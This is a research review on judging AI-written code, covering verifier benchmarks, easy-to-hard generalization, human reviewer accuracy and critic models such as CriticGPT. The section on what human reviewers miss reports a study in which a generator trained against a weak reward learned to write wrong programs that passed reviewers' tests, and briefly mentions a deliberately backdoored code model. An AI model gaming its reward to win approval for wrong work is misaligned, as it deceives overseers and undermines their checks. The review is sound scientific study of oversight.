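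### Is the fall a failure of easy-to-hard generalization?

As in the APPS experiment, we would need a comparison with an evaluator trained on hard lists to tell whether training on easy lists caused the fall from 88.0% to 66.8%.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether training on hard lists helps, but only with the 1.5B model. They trained it on an equal mixture of four kinds of list, so a quarter of the lists had the same kind of near misses as the hard test. The full method then scored 39.1% on the hard test lists, compared with 40.7% after training on easy lists alone. No other method gained as much as one point. Hard labels seem to add nothing for a model of this size, and the low score reflects the limits of the model. A 14B model might well learn more from near misses. Until one is trained on hard lists, nobody can tell how much of the 21-point fall is due to missing labels and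 how much to the harder task.

Another weakness is that the 3,000 hard lists come from only 137 problems, an average of 22 lists per problem. The paper's margin of error for the 66.8%, 0.7 points, assumes that the lists are independent. If an evaluator tends to get either all or none of a problem's lists right, the margin could be as large as 8 points. The fall of 21 points would still exceed that margin, but differences of one or two points between training methods might be due to chance, especially as the researchers trained each evaluator only once.

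Nothing suggests that the problems behind the hard lists are harder to solve. The same weaker generators wrote a correct program for every one of them, and the programs average 186 tokens, compared with 236 in the held-out lists. The programs are also more alike, and this similarity is fairly likely to have caused the fall, rather than the difficulty of the problems.

The test pass rate is also an imperfect measure of closeness. A program that adds 1 to every answer is one edit away from correct, yet it fails every test and would be put in an easy list. A program based on a completely wrong idea can pass 80% of the tests if most of them have the answer YES. A person may therefore find the programs in some hard lists easy to tell apart, and those in some easy lists difficult.

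How much near misses matter in practice depends on how often they occur. In a separate trial on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, each evaluator chose among 16 programs per problem, all written by a 7-billion-parameter generator. Random choice solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect selection 26.2%. The best 14B evaluator reached 24.8%, closing 87% of that gap, while the best 7B and 1.5B evaluators closed 68% and 41%. The 14B evaluator therefore did far better on ordinary batches from a weak generator than one would expect from its score on hard lists. Such batches contain many programs that are badly wrong, and often more than one that is right.

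### Closer misses and newer models

Aletheia's evaluators are small by the standards of late 2026. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on closer misses, using wrong programs that people had submitted to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. In one group of 479, each program had failed at least one of the site's standard tests but scored at least 60 points out of 100. In another group of 1,046, each program had passed all the standard tests and was shown to be wrong only when another user found an input that broke it.

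Without running the programs, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 85.0% of the first group and 75.7% of the second. GPT-5.5, the stronger of the two models, rejected 91.9% and 89.9%, so programs that had passed a full test suite were only slightly harder for it to catch than those that hadn't.

Every program in these groups is wrong, so an evaluator can do well by rejecting everything. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, rejected 87% and 88% of the two groups. But Deng and colleagues also required the evaluator to supply an input that would break each program it rejected. Qwen's inputs worked for only 17% of the first group and 11% of the second, compared with 79% and 77% for GPT-5.5. On a different set that includes correct programs, Qwen accepted only 25% of the correct ones for harder problems, while GPT-5.5 accepted 80%. Qwen's high rejection rates therefore mostly reflect a general tendency to reject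 programs, whereas GPT-5.5's mostly reflect detection of real errors.

That second set, USACO-Judge, has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The problems vary in difficulty, and the wrong programs range from those that fail most tests to near misses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 94.8% of the programs correctly on the easier problems and 82.4% on the harder ones, and GPT-5.5 judged 94.4% and 90.8%. Near misses are somewhat rarer among the easier problems, so part of the decline may come from comparison difficulty. Gu and colleagues found no link between solving and judging in their experiments, but most of their problems were short exercises, and the decline on USACO-Judge still suggests that their finding may not hold over a wider range of problems.

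Deng and colleagues also trained their own evaluator, and unlike Aletheia's, it learned from near misses. About 40% of its 20,000 training programs scored between 76 and 99 points out of 100. Training raised its rejection rate for the programs that had passed all the standard tests from 67% to 83%, and its accuracy on the harder USACO problems from 65% to 85%. The near misses may not explain these gains, because the evaluator can also run code and most of its reward came from finding inputs that break a program.

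Near misses used in training also need to be labelled as wrong. *CodeScaler* describes a trial that counted programs as good examples if they passed more than 70% of the tests. The resulting reward model was worse for selecting programs and for training a generator than one trained to prefer only fully correct programs.

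## Judging code the evaluator could not write

Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on easy problems because they expected the ability to judge to carry over to hard problems better than the ability to solve. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Checking a solution takes less skill than producing one.
2. A model can therefore judge solutions to some problems that it can't solve.
3. Labels on easy problems are enough to teach a model to check, and the same way of checking works on harder problems.
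4. An evaluator trained on easy problems therefore stays reliable at a level of difficulty where a generator trained on the same problems fails.

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use factoring as an example of "verification asymmetry", the idea that checking is often easier than solving. The two factors are all the evidence a checker needs, and multiplying them gets only slightly harder as the numbers grow. Programs rarely come with evidence of correctness that is this easy to check.

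### Refuting a program and certifying one

One failing input proves a program wrong, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the program once. A program that passes a million tests could still fail on another input, so checking may be much easier than writing when the program is wrong, but not when it is right.

A formal proof can establish that a program is correct, but someone must first state the task in a formal language and then find the proof. *VERINA*, a benchmark described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), requires models to write a program, a formal specification and a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. The best models in that early test wrote correct code 61.4% of the time and a successful proof 3.6% of the time. Models have since become far better at writing Lean proofs, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification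 omits the requirement that output be sorted, a program that returns unsorted output can still have a valid proof of correctness.

An evaluator that finds no bug still has to give a verdict. If it accepts by default, it will accept more wrong programs as the bugs get harder to find. Rejecting by default instead means it will reject more correct programs as they get harder to understand.

Shi and colleagues argue that finding an input that makes a program fail is often no easier than solving the original problem. They count an input as a success only if it obeys the problem's rules, a known correct solution handles it, and the program being tested fails on it. The known solution supplies the right output, so an evaluator without one has to work out that output itself. Checking the rules can also be hard. For example, a problem might guarantee that a network contains a route visiting every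 point exactly once, and confirming this is a notoriously difficult problem. Experts had to write or repair the checking programs in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for problems rated above 2000 on Codeforces.

An evaluator that can't write a fast solution can sometimes judge one by comparing it with a slow solution. In the APPS problem about counting even substrings, the fast solution adds i to the count for every even digit in position i, counting from 1. Suppose a candidate program adds i − 1 instead. The evaluator can write a slow program that checks every substring with two loops, then run both programs on the string "2". The slow program returns 1 and the candidate returns 0, so the candidate is wrong. This method finds a bug only if it shows up on inputs small enough for the slow program, and it can't prove that the candidate is correct.

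Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, measured how well models find failing inputs. They collected 324 wrong submissions to Codeforces and asked each model to write a script that prints an input on which the submission fails. They estimated how many of the problems each model could solve from its contest rating. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Programs broken | Programs broken when shown a correct solution |
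|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the difference between solving and refuting, because the bugs are unusually subtle. The researchers excluded programs that random inputs could break, and favored those that had passed the official tests before another contestant broke them. The last column is more informative, and shows that seeing a correct solution made almost no difference, so inability to solve the problem was not these models' main difficulty. Telling the models to write a slow solution and search for disagreements did not fix their poor performance either. About 30% of those attempts ended with a false alarm because the slow solution was itself wrong.

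These results are from early 2025, and newer models do much better. In the 2026 experiments by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 supplied a valid input that exposed the bug for 77% of the wrong programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests. The two sets of programs differ, but such a large improvement suggests that the earlier models' weakness was temporary.

### Verification of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning

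Zhou and colleagues ran the most systematic study of how difficulty affects judging, but they tested mathematics, knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning rather than code. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average solve rate across all 15 models. Each model then served as a generative verifier, judging eight answers per problem from each of the 15 models, half of them correct where possible.

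On harder problems, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no steady trend. The verifiers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the candidate's, and their own solutions were more often wrong on harder problems. Another model read the verifiers' reasoning and found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the cases in the hard group where they rejected a correct answer.

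Some of the wrongful rejections may have been reasonable. The study counts an answer as correct if its final result is right, and the knowledge and reasoning problems are mostly multiple-choice. A model that guesses on a hard question will sometimes pick the right option for bad reasons, and a verifier that rejects the answer for its bad reasoning will be marked wrong. But the same trend appears in mathematics, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

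In mathematics, stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. If the same holds for code, a generator's errors will become harder for a fixed evaluator to detect as reinforcement learning improves the generator.

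The evidence from code is mixed. Aletheia's largest evaluator scored only about four points lower when the code came from stronger generators. Gu and colleagues found that wrong programs from weaker and stronger models were equally hard to judge, but they had first discarded programs that failed a weak check, such as those that crashed. This filtering probably removed many of the obvious errors that would have made the weaker models' programs easier to reject.

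Zhou and colleagues also compared each verifier's accuracy with its own ability to solve the problems. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%. On problems with average solve rates of 40% to 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's ability. On easy problems, with solve rates of 80% to 90%, it rose sharply once the verifier could solve more than about 90% of them. On hard problems, with solve rates of 10% to 30%, it leveled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly improved with ability in the other two subjects.

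The results for hard problems are evidence against the idea that checking stays easy when solving is hard. But "hard" here means hard for these 15 models, so the results don't show a fixed limit. A leading model from late 2026 would solve many of the same problems, which would make them easy or medium for that model.

### Early judges of code

The simplest evaluator of code is a general-purpose model prompted to say whether a program is correct. The first such evaluators were poor. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge about 2,700 Java and Python functions in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. By the odds formula for test suites, its approval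 of a Java function multiplies the odds that the function is correct by only 72/50, or 1.44. The smallest models agreed with the test results no more often than by chance.

Competition problems gave similar results. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 100 competition-level tasks from APPS, showing them a correct reference program as well as the one to be judged. Five models asked directly for a verdict scored between 41% and 65%, where guessing would give 50% if right and wrong programs were equally common. OpenAI's early reasoning models scored higher, at 75% for o1-preview and 78% for o1-mini. Most of the judges did little better than guessing, even with the reference program.

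Much of this weakness came from how the models judged. Wang and colleagues split the judgment into smaller questions and had the model trace the program line by line on sample inputs written by GPT-4o. One 16-billion-parameter model improved from 41% to 80%. Tracing accounted for about 13 of those points, raising the score of the same search from 65% to 78%. Changing the prompt could help too. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), asking GPT-4o to compare the program's behavior with the required behavior raised its HumanEval score from 52% to 85%. But the same prompt lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on another set of basic Python problems from 67% to 63%.

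### The same model as solver and judge

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving and judging directly. They had GPT-4o write several solutions to each problem and kept one right and one wrong. Four models, including GPT-4o itself, then either solved the problems themselves or chose between the two solutions. The table gives the percentage of successes:

| Model | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging |
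|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

All four models were better at judging solutions than producing them in mathematics, but the reverse was true in code. There were only 42 coding problems, and the scoring was strict because a judge saw each pair of solutions in both orders and had to pick the right one both times. Random guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. Even so, the difference between the two subjects is hard to attribute to chance or scoring, because the same rules applied to both.

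A likely reason is that a solution in mathematics usually ends in a short answer, which a judge that has solved the problem can quickly compare with its own. Two correct programs may not share a single line, so a judge that has written its own correct program still has to work out whether the candidate does the same thing. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems. If it had picked the right program whenever it could solve the problem, and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 80% as a judge, but it scored 60%.

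Another result in *JudgeBench* points the same way. GPT-4o judged the pairs with two prompts, one for a verdict alone and one for its own answer followed by a verdict. With the second prompt, its score rose from 66% to 75% in mathematics but fell from 62% to 60% in coding. The differences are only five mathematics problems and one coding problem, so they are only suggestive.

Earlier models were weak at judging code on this test, but OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, later judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

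### *CodeJudgeBench*

*CodeJudgeBench* is a harder and much larger test, with 5,352 pairs based on contest problems and written by stronger models from 2025. For code generation, the judge chooses between two programs. For repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes. For test generation, it chooses between two test cases, each an input with its expected output, and has to tell which output is right. These are some of the results, where guessing gives 50%:

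| Judge | Code generation | Repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at judging code generation falls from 98.9% on easy pairs to 90.0% on medium and 62.2% on hard ones. The benchmark sorts pairs into these tiers by how many of the strongest judges got them right, so judges are bound to do worse on the harder tiers. The tiers don't show whether the underlying problems are harder to solve.

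Swapping the order of the two candidates, which has nothing to do with correctness, also changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, a model trained specifically for judging, consistently favored whichever candidate came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly, but only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. All 12 judges in this comparison did better on Claude's programs than on Gemini's, so the gap can't be due only to Gemini missing its own mistakes. If Gemini was the stronger programmer, as it probably was, this agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found outside code. But the comparison includes a problem only if the model wrote both a correct and an incorrect program for it, and stronger models tend to fail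 on harder problems. The results therefore don't separate the effect of which model wrote the code from the effect of the problem.

Judging one program at a time was harder than comparing two. When QwQ-32B scored each program separately from 1 to 5, it gave the two programs the same score 47% of the time. When the scores differed, the right program got the higher score in 86% of cases. Seeing two programs side by side probably helps because their differences show the judge where to look, whereas an evaluator deciding whether to accept a single program has no second program to compare it with.

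The newest judges in *CodeJudgeBench* date from mid-2025. More recently, Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, on the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, where it accepted 80% of the correct programs for the harder problems. Its overall accuracy on those problems was 90.8%, so it must have rejected more than 90.8% of the wrong programs, which means it still found correct programs harder to recognize than wrong ones.

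### Judging one's own programs and tests

A model that both generates and evaluates code may repeat the same misunderstanding in both roles. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests, whose problems run from A, the easiest, to F.

DeepSeek-V3 judged human solutions less accurately as the problems got harder. On its own solutions, accuracy fell at first but rose again on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model can recognize its own mistakes. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of its programs for the hardest problems are wrong, so a judge that rejects most of them will score well without finding the bugs. The true positive rate would help decide between these explanations, but there are few correct programs to measure it on. The model also accepted its own programs more readily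 than those by QwQ-32B. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that models judge their own wrong programs worse than those of other models.

Models also wrote test cases for the problems they were solving. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed its own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than the official ones. When a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the difference was at most about 5 points. Most of the difference therefore came from the model's expected outputs. The model may have chosen simple inputs whose outputs were easy to work out, or misread the problem in the same way when writing the program and the tests. On the F problems, some programs that failed the official tests passed the model's own.

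Using a different model as the judge may not remove the shared errors. The researchers recorded which tests each wrong program failed and compared these patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, even when different models had written them, while the failure patterns of human-written programs varied much more.

### Does the evaluator solve the problem and compare?

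An evaluator could reach its verdicts by solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the candidate. If that is all it does, its accuracy is easy to predict. Let s be the chance that the evaluator solves the problem, and m the chance that its solution, when wrong, makes the same mistake as a wrong candidate. If it compares solutions perfectly, then

true positive rate = s

false positive rate = (1 − s) × m

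Suppose m is 5%. On problems the evaluator solves 90% of the time, it accepts 90% of correct candidates and 0.5% of wrong ones. On problems it solves 10% of the time, it accepts 10% of correct candidates and 4.5% of wrong ones. As problems get harder, it comes to reject nearly all correct solutions, while still rejecting nearly all wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which fewer correct answers were accepted on hard problems but error detection showed no steady change.

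But comparison can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Under the formula, m would have to be at least 83% even if the verifier solved none of the problems. The verifier much more likely accepted these answers because Qwen3-32B's well-organized reasoning made them look correct.

A generally more capable model would be better at both solving and judging, so the correlation between them doesn't settle the question. The *JudgeBench* comparison and most of the *CodeJudgeBench* results don't settle it either, because the researchers instructed the judges to write their own answer first. Most of the evidence from code is against pure comparison. Models that saw a correct solution still failed to find failing inputs, and judges that saw a reference program still did badly on APPS. Gu and colleagues found no link between solving and judging, but this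 is weaker evidence because most of their models judged little better than chance, so any link would have been hard to detect.

Several experiments could separate the two ways of judging more cleanly:

- **Use problems the evaluator never solves**, say in 64 attempts. An evaluator that only compares will accept almost no correct programs. One that checks the code should still accept correct programs more often than wrong ones.
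- **Give it a reference solution with a hidden bug.** An evaluator that compares will accept candidates with the same bug and reject correct ones. One that checks should notice that the reference is wrong.
- **Compare the candidates' errors with its own.** If the evaluator compares, the wrong programs it accepts should mostly produce the same wrong outputs as its own failed attempts.

Requiring a failing input for each rejection, as Deng and colleagues did, would not separate them, because the input doesn't reveal how the evaluator found the bug.

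The answer matters most for problems the evaluator cannot solve. An evaluator that only compares programs with its own solution would be nearly useless there, and training it on easy problems would help only if it became better at solving hard ones. If it provided the reward for reinforcement learning, it could hold back a generator that had become better than it at solving problems, because it would reject most of the generator's correct programs and sometimes reward programs that repeated its own mistakes.

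An evaluator that checks the code could find real bugs in programs it couldn't have written. Its acceptances would be less reliable than its bug reports, because accepting a program would mean only that it had looked for a bug and found none. Acceptances would be even less reliable on harder problems, where correct programs are rarer and the remaining bugs are harder to find.

Comparing a candidate with a slow but simple program falls between the two. The evaluator still has to solve a problem, but an easier one than the generator did. The method depends on whether the evaluator can write the simple program, which is often possible for contest problems because much of their difficulty is in making the program fast. It helps less when the hard part is working out what the program should do, because the slow version requires the same understanding as the fast one.

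## What human reviewers miss

In the APPS and Aletheia experiments, the labels for the easy cases came from unit tests. Where no tests exist, people have to label the programs, and only those they judge reliably count as easy. Wen and colleagues measured how often reviewers are wrong, and how much worse they do after a generator has been trained to pass the kind of check that reviewers make.

### Ten minutes per program

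The researchers hired 20 students, mostly in computer science and electronic engineering, and gave each of them ten practice programs. They kept the ten students who neither cheated nor made careless mistakes, such as writing tests in the wrong input format. All of them had experience with Python, and some had entered programming contests.

Each evaluator had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators rated their confidence that the program was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $9 for a fully confident verdict if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of APPS tests, about 34 per problem, although these tests accept some wrong programs.

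The generator was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, trained to imitate the reference solutions in APPS. Human evaluators misjudged 31.3% of its programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later measured this generator's accuracy at about 35% in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Rejecting every program unread would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time, so ten minutes of work improved overall accuracy only slightly.

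### A reward modelled on the reviewers

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how their human evaluators checked code. The evaluators relied heavily on tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings.

The researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the original generator passed.

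This reward, based on two easy tests, predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as a second reviewer's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The program's actual correctness, measured by the full test suite, was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.49.

Wen and colleagues then trained the generator against this reward with PPO and compared the two versions on 250 problems. Evaluators didn't know which version had written a program, and they never saw the same problem twice.

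Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, which is close to chance and worse than rejecting everything. On problems that both versions of the generator got wrong, the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so this rise can't come from the trained generator failing on a different set of problems.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained generator's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

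The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The false positive comparison used only about 100 problems, so the 18-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, and a test across evaluators gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Why the programs became harder to judge

The original generator's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained generator's wrong programs could pass all three to five, even though the generator had never seen the tests. In one case, the trained generator's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original generator's program.

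The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to read, so evaluators had more trouble finding an error by following the logic. Evaluators relied on testing instead, where the trained generator's programs looked best. They often began by scanning for fragile code, such as a line that might read past the end of a list, but this shortcut became less useful because the trained generator wrote fewer lines of that kind.

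Before training, simple tests can be informative even though some wrong programs pass them by luck. In an invented example, a generator writes 100 programs, 35 correct and 65 wrong, and two simple tests pass all the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 35 of the 55 passing programs, or 64%, are correct. If training leaves the number of correct programs unchanged but teaches the generator to get more wrong programs past the tests, raising their number from 20 to 45, only 35 of the 80 passing programs, or 44%, are correct. This drop comes from a higher false positive rate, whereas harder problems weaken a test suite by lowering the solve rate.

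The agreement of 0.59 between reward and reviewers didn't predict this, because it measures how well the reward matched their verdicts on average, and training moves a generator towards the cases where the reward is wrong. Similarly, if an evaluator trained on easy labels is highly accurate on a fixed set of easy programs, that doesn't show its scores will stay accurate when a generator is trained to raise them.

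In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the generator only for passing all the APPS tests. On 160 of the 250 problems, correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The gap between the simple tests and the full suite was probably the main cause.

The researchers also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically with a probe on the generator's activations. A similar method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. The probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from this experiment, so a detector that works on planted errors can still fail on those that arise during ordinary training.

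### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the study and argue that its training set-up was unrealistic. The generator could read only the first 384 tokens of each programming prompt, which cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases. The programs it wrote were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code for reasons unrelated to the reviewers.

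They did not repeat the programming experiment, so it is unknown how much these limits mattered. The control experiment is some evidence that the limits weren't the main cause. If it used the same limits, as seems likely, changing the reward alone was enough to produce more correct programs and far fewer misleading ones. The limits could still have made the effect larger.

The objection is more serious for the other half of the study, where models answered questions about long stories. The reward models never saw the story, and the generator usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated one version of that experiment with the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared, although they did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them that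 they had restricted the information deliberately, because real judges also work with limited time and information.

Only the question-answering half of the experiment used learned evaluators. In the programming half, the reward came from two fixed tests that stood in for human feedback. The experiment therefore can't show whether a reward model trained on thousands of reviewers' verdicts would miss the same kinds of bugs as the reviewers, or would learn from the bugs they caught to recognize some that they missed.

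The study's other limits are the small generator, the ten-minute deadline and the use of students who gave only a yes-or-no verdict. A leading model from late 2026 would solve many of these problems, so it would have less incentive to write programs that merely pass simple tests, though it would still have that incentive on problems it couldn't solve.

### How much professionals catch

More experienced reviewers with more time also miss many issues. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, averaging 11 years of programming experience, to review Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had inserted 48 issues into 12 programs. Reviewers working without help found a median of 50% of them.

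That figure is more about code quality than correctness. Only about 14 of the 48 issues were functional defects, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The researchers also excluded very obvious bugs, such as those that crash the program. They found no significant difference in detection between types of issue, but with so few functional defects they could have missed a large difference.

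Reviewers who started from a ChatGPT review, which on average listed 42% of the inserted issues, also ended with a median of 50%. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, so they added little of their own. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of automated code reviewers, still cites this experiment as a reason not to trust model-written reviews too much. Human reviewers are not a safe standard of comparison either, since the contractors McAleese and colleagues paid to review code caught fewer bugs than the critic models did.

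Reviewers miss some flaws because their attention is elsewhere. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of detecting a vulnerability eightfold. Adding a security checklist didn't significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist matched the vulnerabilities in the code. Many reviewers could evidently recognize the flaw but weren't looking for it. A developer who collects labels can therefore improve them by telling reviewers what kind of error to look for, but only if the developer knows what kind to expect.

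There is less evidence on model-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This figure measures effort rather than the share of defects reviewers catch, and the extra rounds could mean that the code contains more defects, that reviewers trust it less, or that it is harder to understand.

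### Easy to solve, hard to judge

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers saw a correct function from HumanEval with a model-written assertion, a short statement about what the function's output must satisfy. They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but recognized only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. By the odds formula for test suites, a programmer's approval multiplied the odds that an assertion was correct by only 73.9/51.0, or about 1.45.

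One of the functions was a correct solution to the problem that ChatGPT got wrong, which asks for the elements two lists share, without duplicates. This assertion about its output, `ret`, is wrong:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The expression on the right of the assertion collects the 1 from `l1` twice, giving [1, 1], so the assertion rejects a correct output. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

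In a follow-up study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through an input that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They were less likely to check an assertion this way if they didn't already suspect it. This fits the timings in the main experiment, where programmers took an average of 123 seconds to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

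Discarding the labels that reviewers felt unsure about would not have helped. The programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Explanations written by a model didn't improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with explanations that left out part of what the assertion required than with complete ones, and more confident than with no explanation. Confidence was more useful in the study by Wen and colleagues. When evaluators there approved the trained generator's wrong programs, they usually rated them 75% rather than 100% likely to be correct. But the study's payments discouraged evaluators from answering 50%, so these ratings aren't reliable probabilities.

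The results undermine the assumption that people can accurately label solutions to problems they find easy to solve, although judging an assertion differs from judging a whole program, and the researchers chose functions for which a model had written a plausible wrong assertion. Limiting the training set to introductory problems, as Sun and colleagues did, works when tests provide the labels. With human labels, developers would also need to measure the reviewers' error rate, for instance by having experts recheck a random sample without a time limit. They would have to repeat the check as the generator trains, because its later programs may not resemble the ones reviewers could label reliably at the start.

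## Critic models trained to find bugs

The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study often approved wrong programs because they never tried an input that would have exposed the bug. A critic can point them to a suspected bug, which they may be able to check with one test instead of searching the whole program.

In an example from McAleese and colleagues, the task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT, the critic they trained at OpenAI, quoted this line and warned that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer can confirm this in a minute, because the path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`. The same reviewer would learn only that something might be wrong if the critic gave a score of 0.3 instead.

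The reviewer still has to separate real bugs from false or trivial ones. CriticGPT flagged a function for opening files only for reading, although the task description did not include writing to files.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

CriticGPT grew out of an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of short texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human-written critiques, then showed up to eight model-written critiques to people reviewing a summary. When the summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the critiques probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The summary writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms to be valid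 with the critiques (71%) as without them (73%), so the critiques did not simply lead reviewers to accept more false complaints.

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model itself rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. The gap is then

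quality of the answer chosen by detection − quality of the answer chosen by critique

A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws it can't describe. The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and for reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because the second method includes a check that discards false criticisms, and the first doesn't. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing summaries, but the gap for summaries stayed about the same as the models grew.

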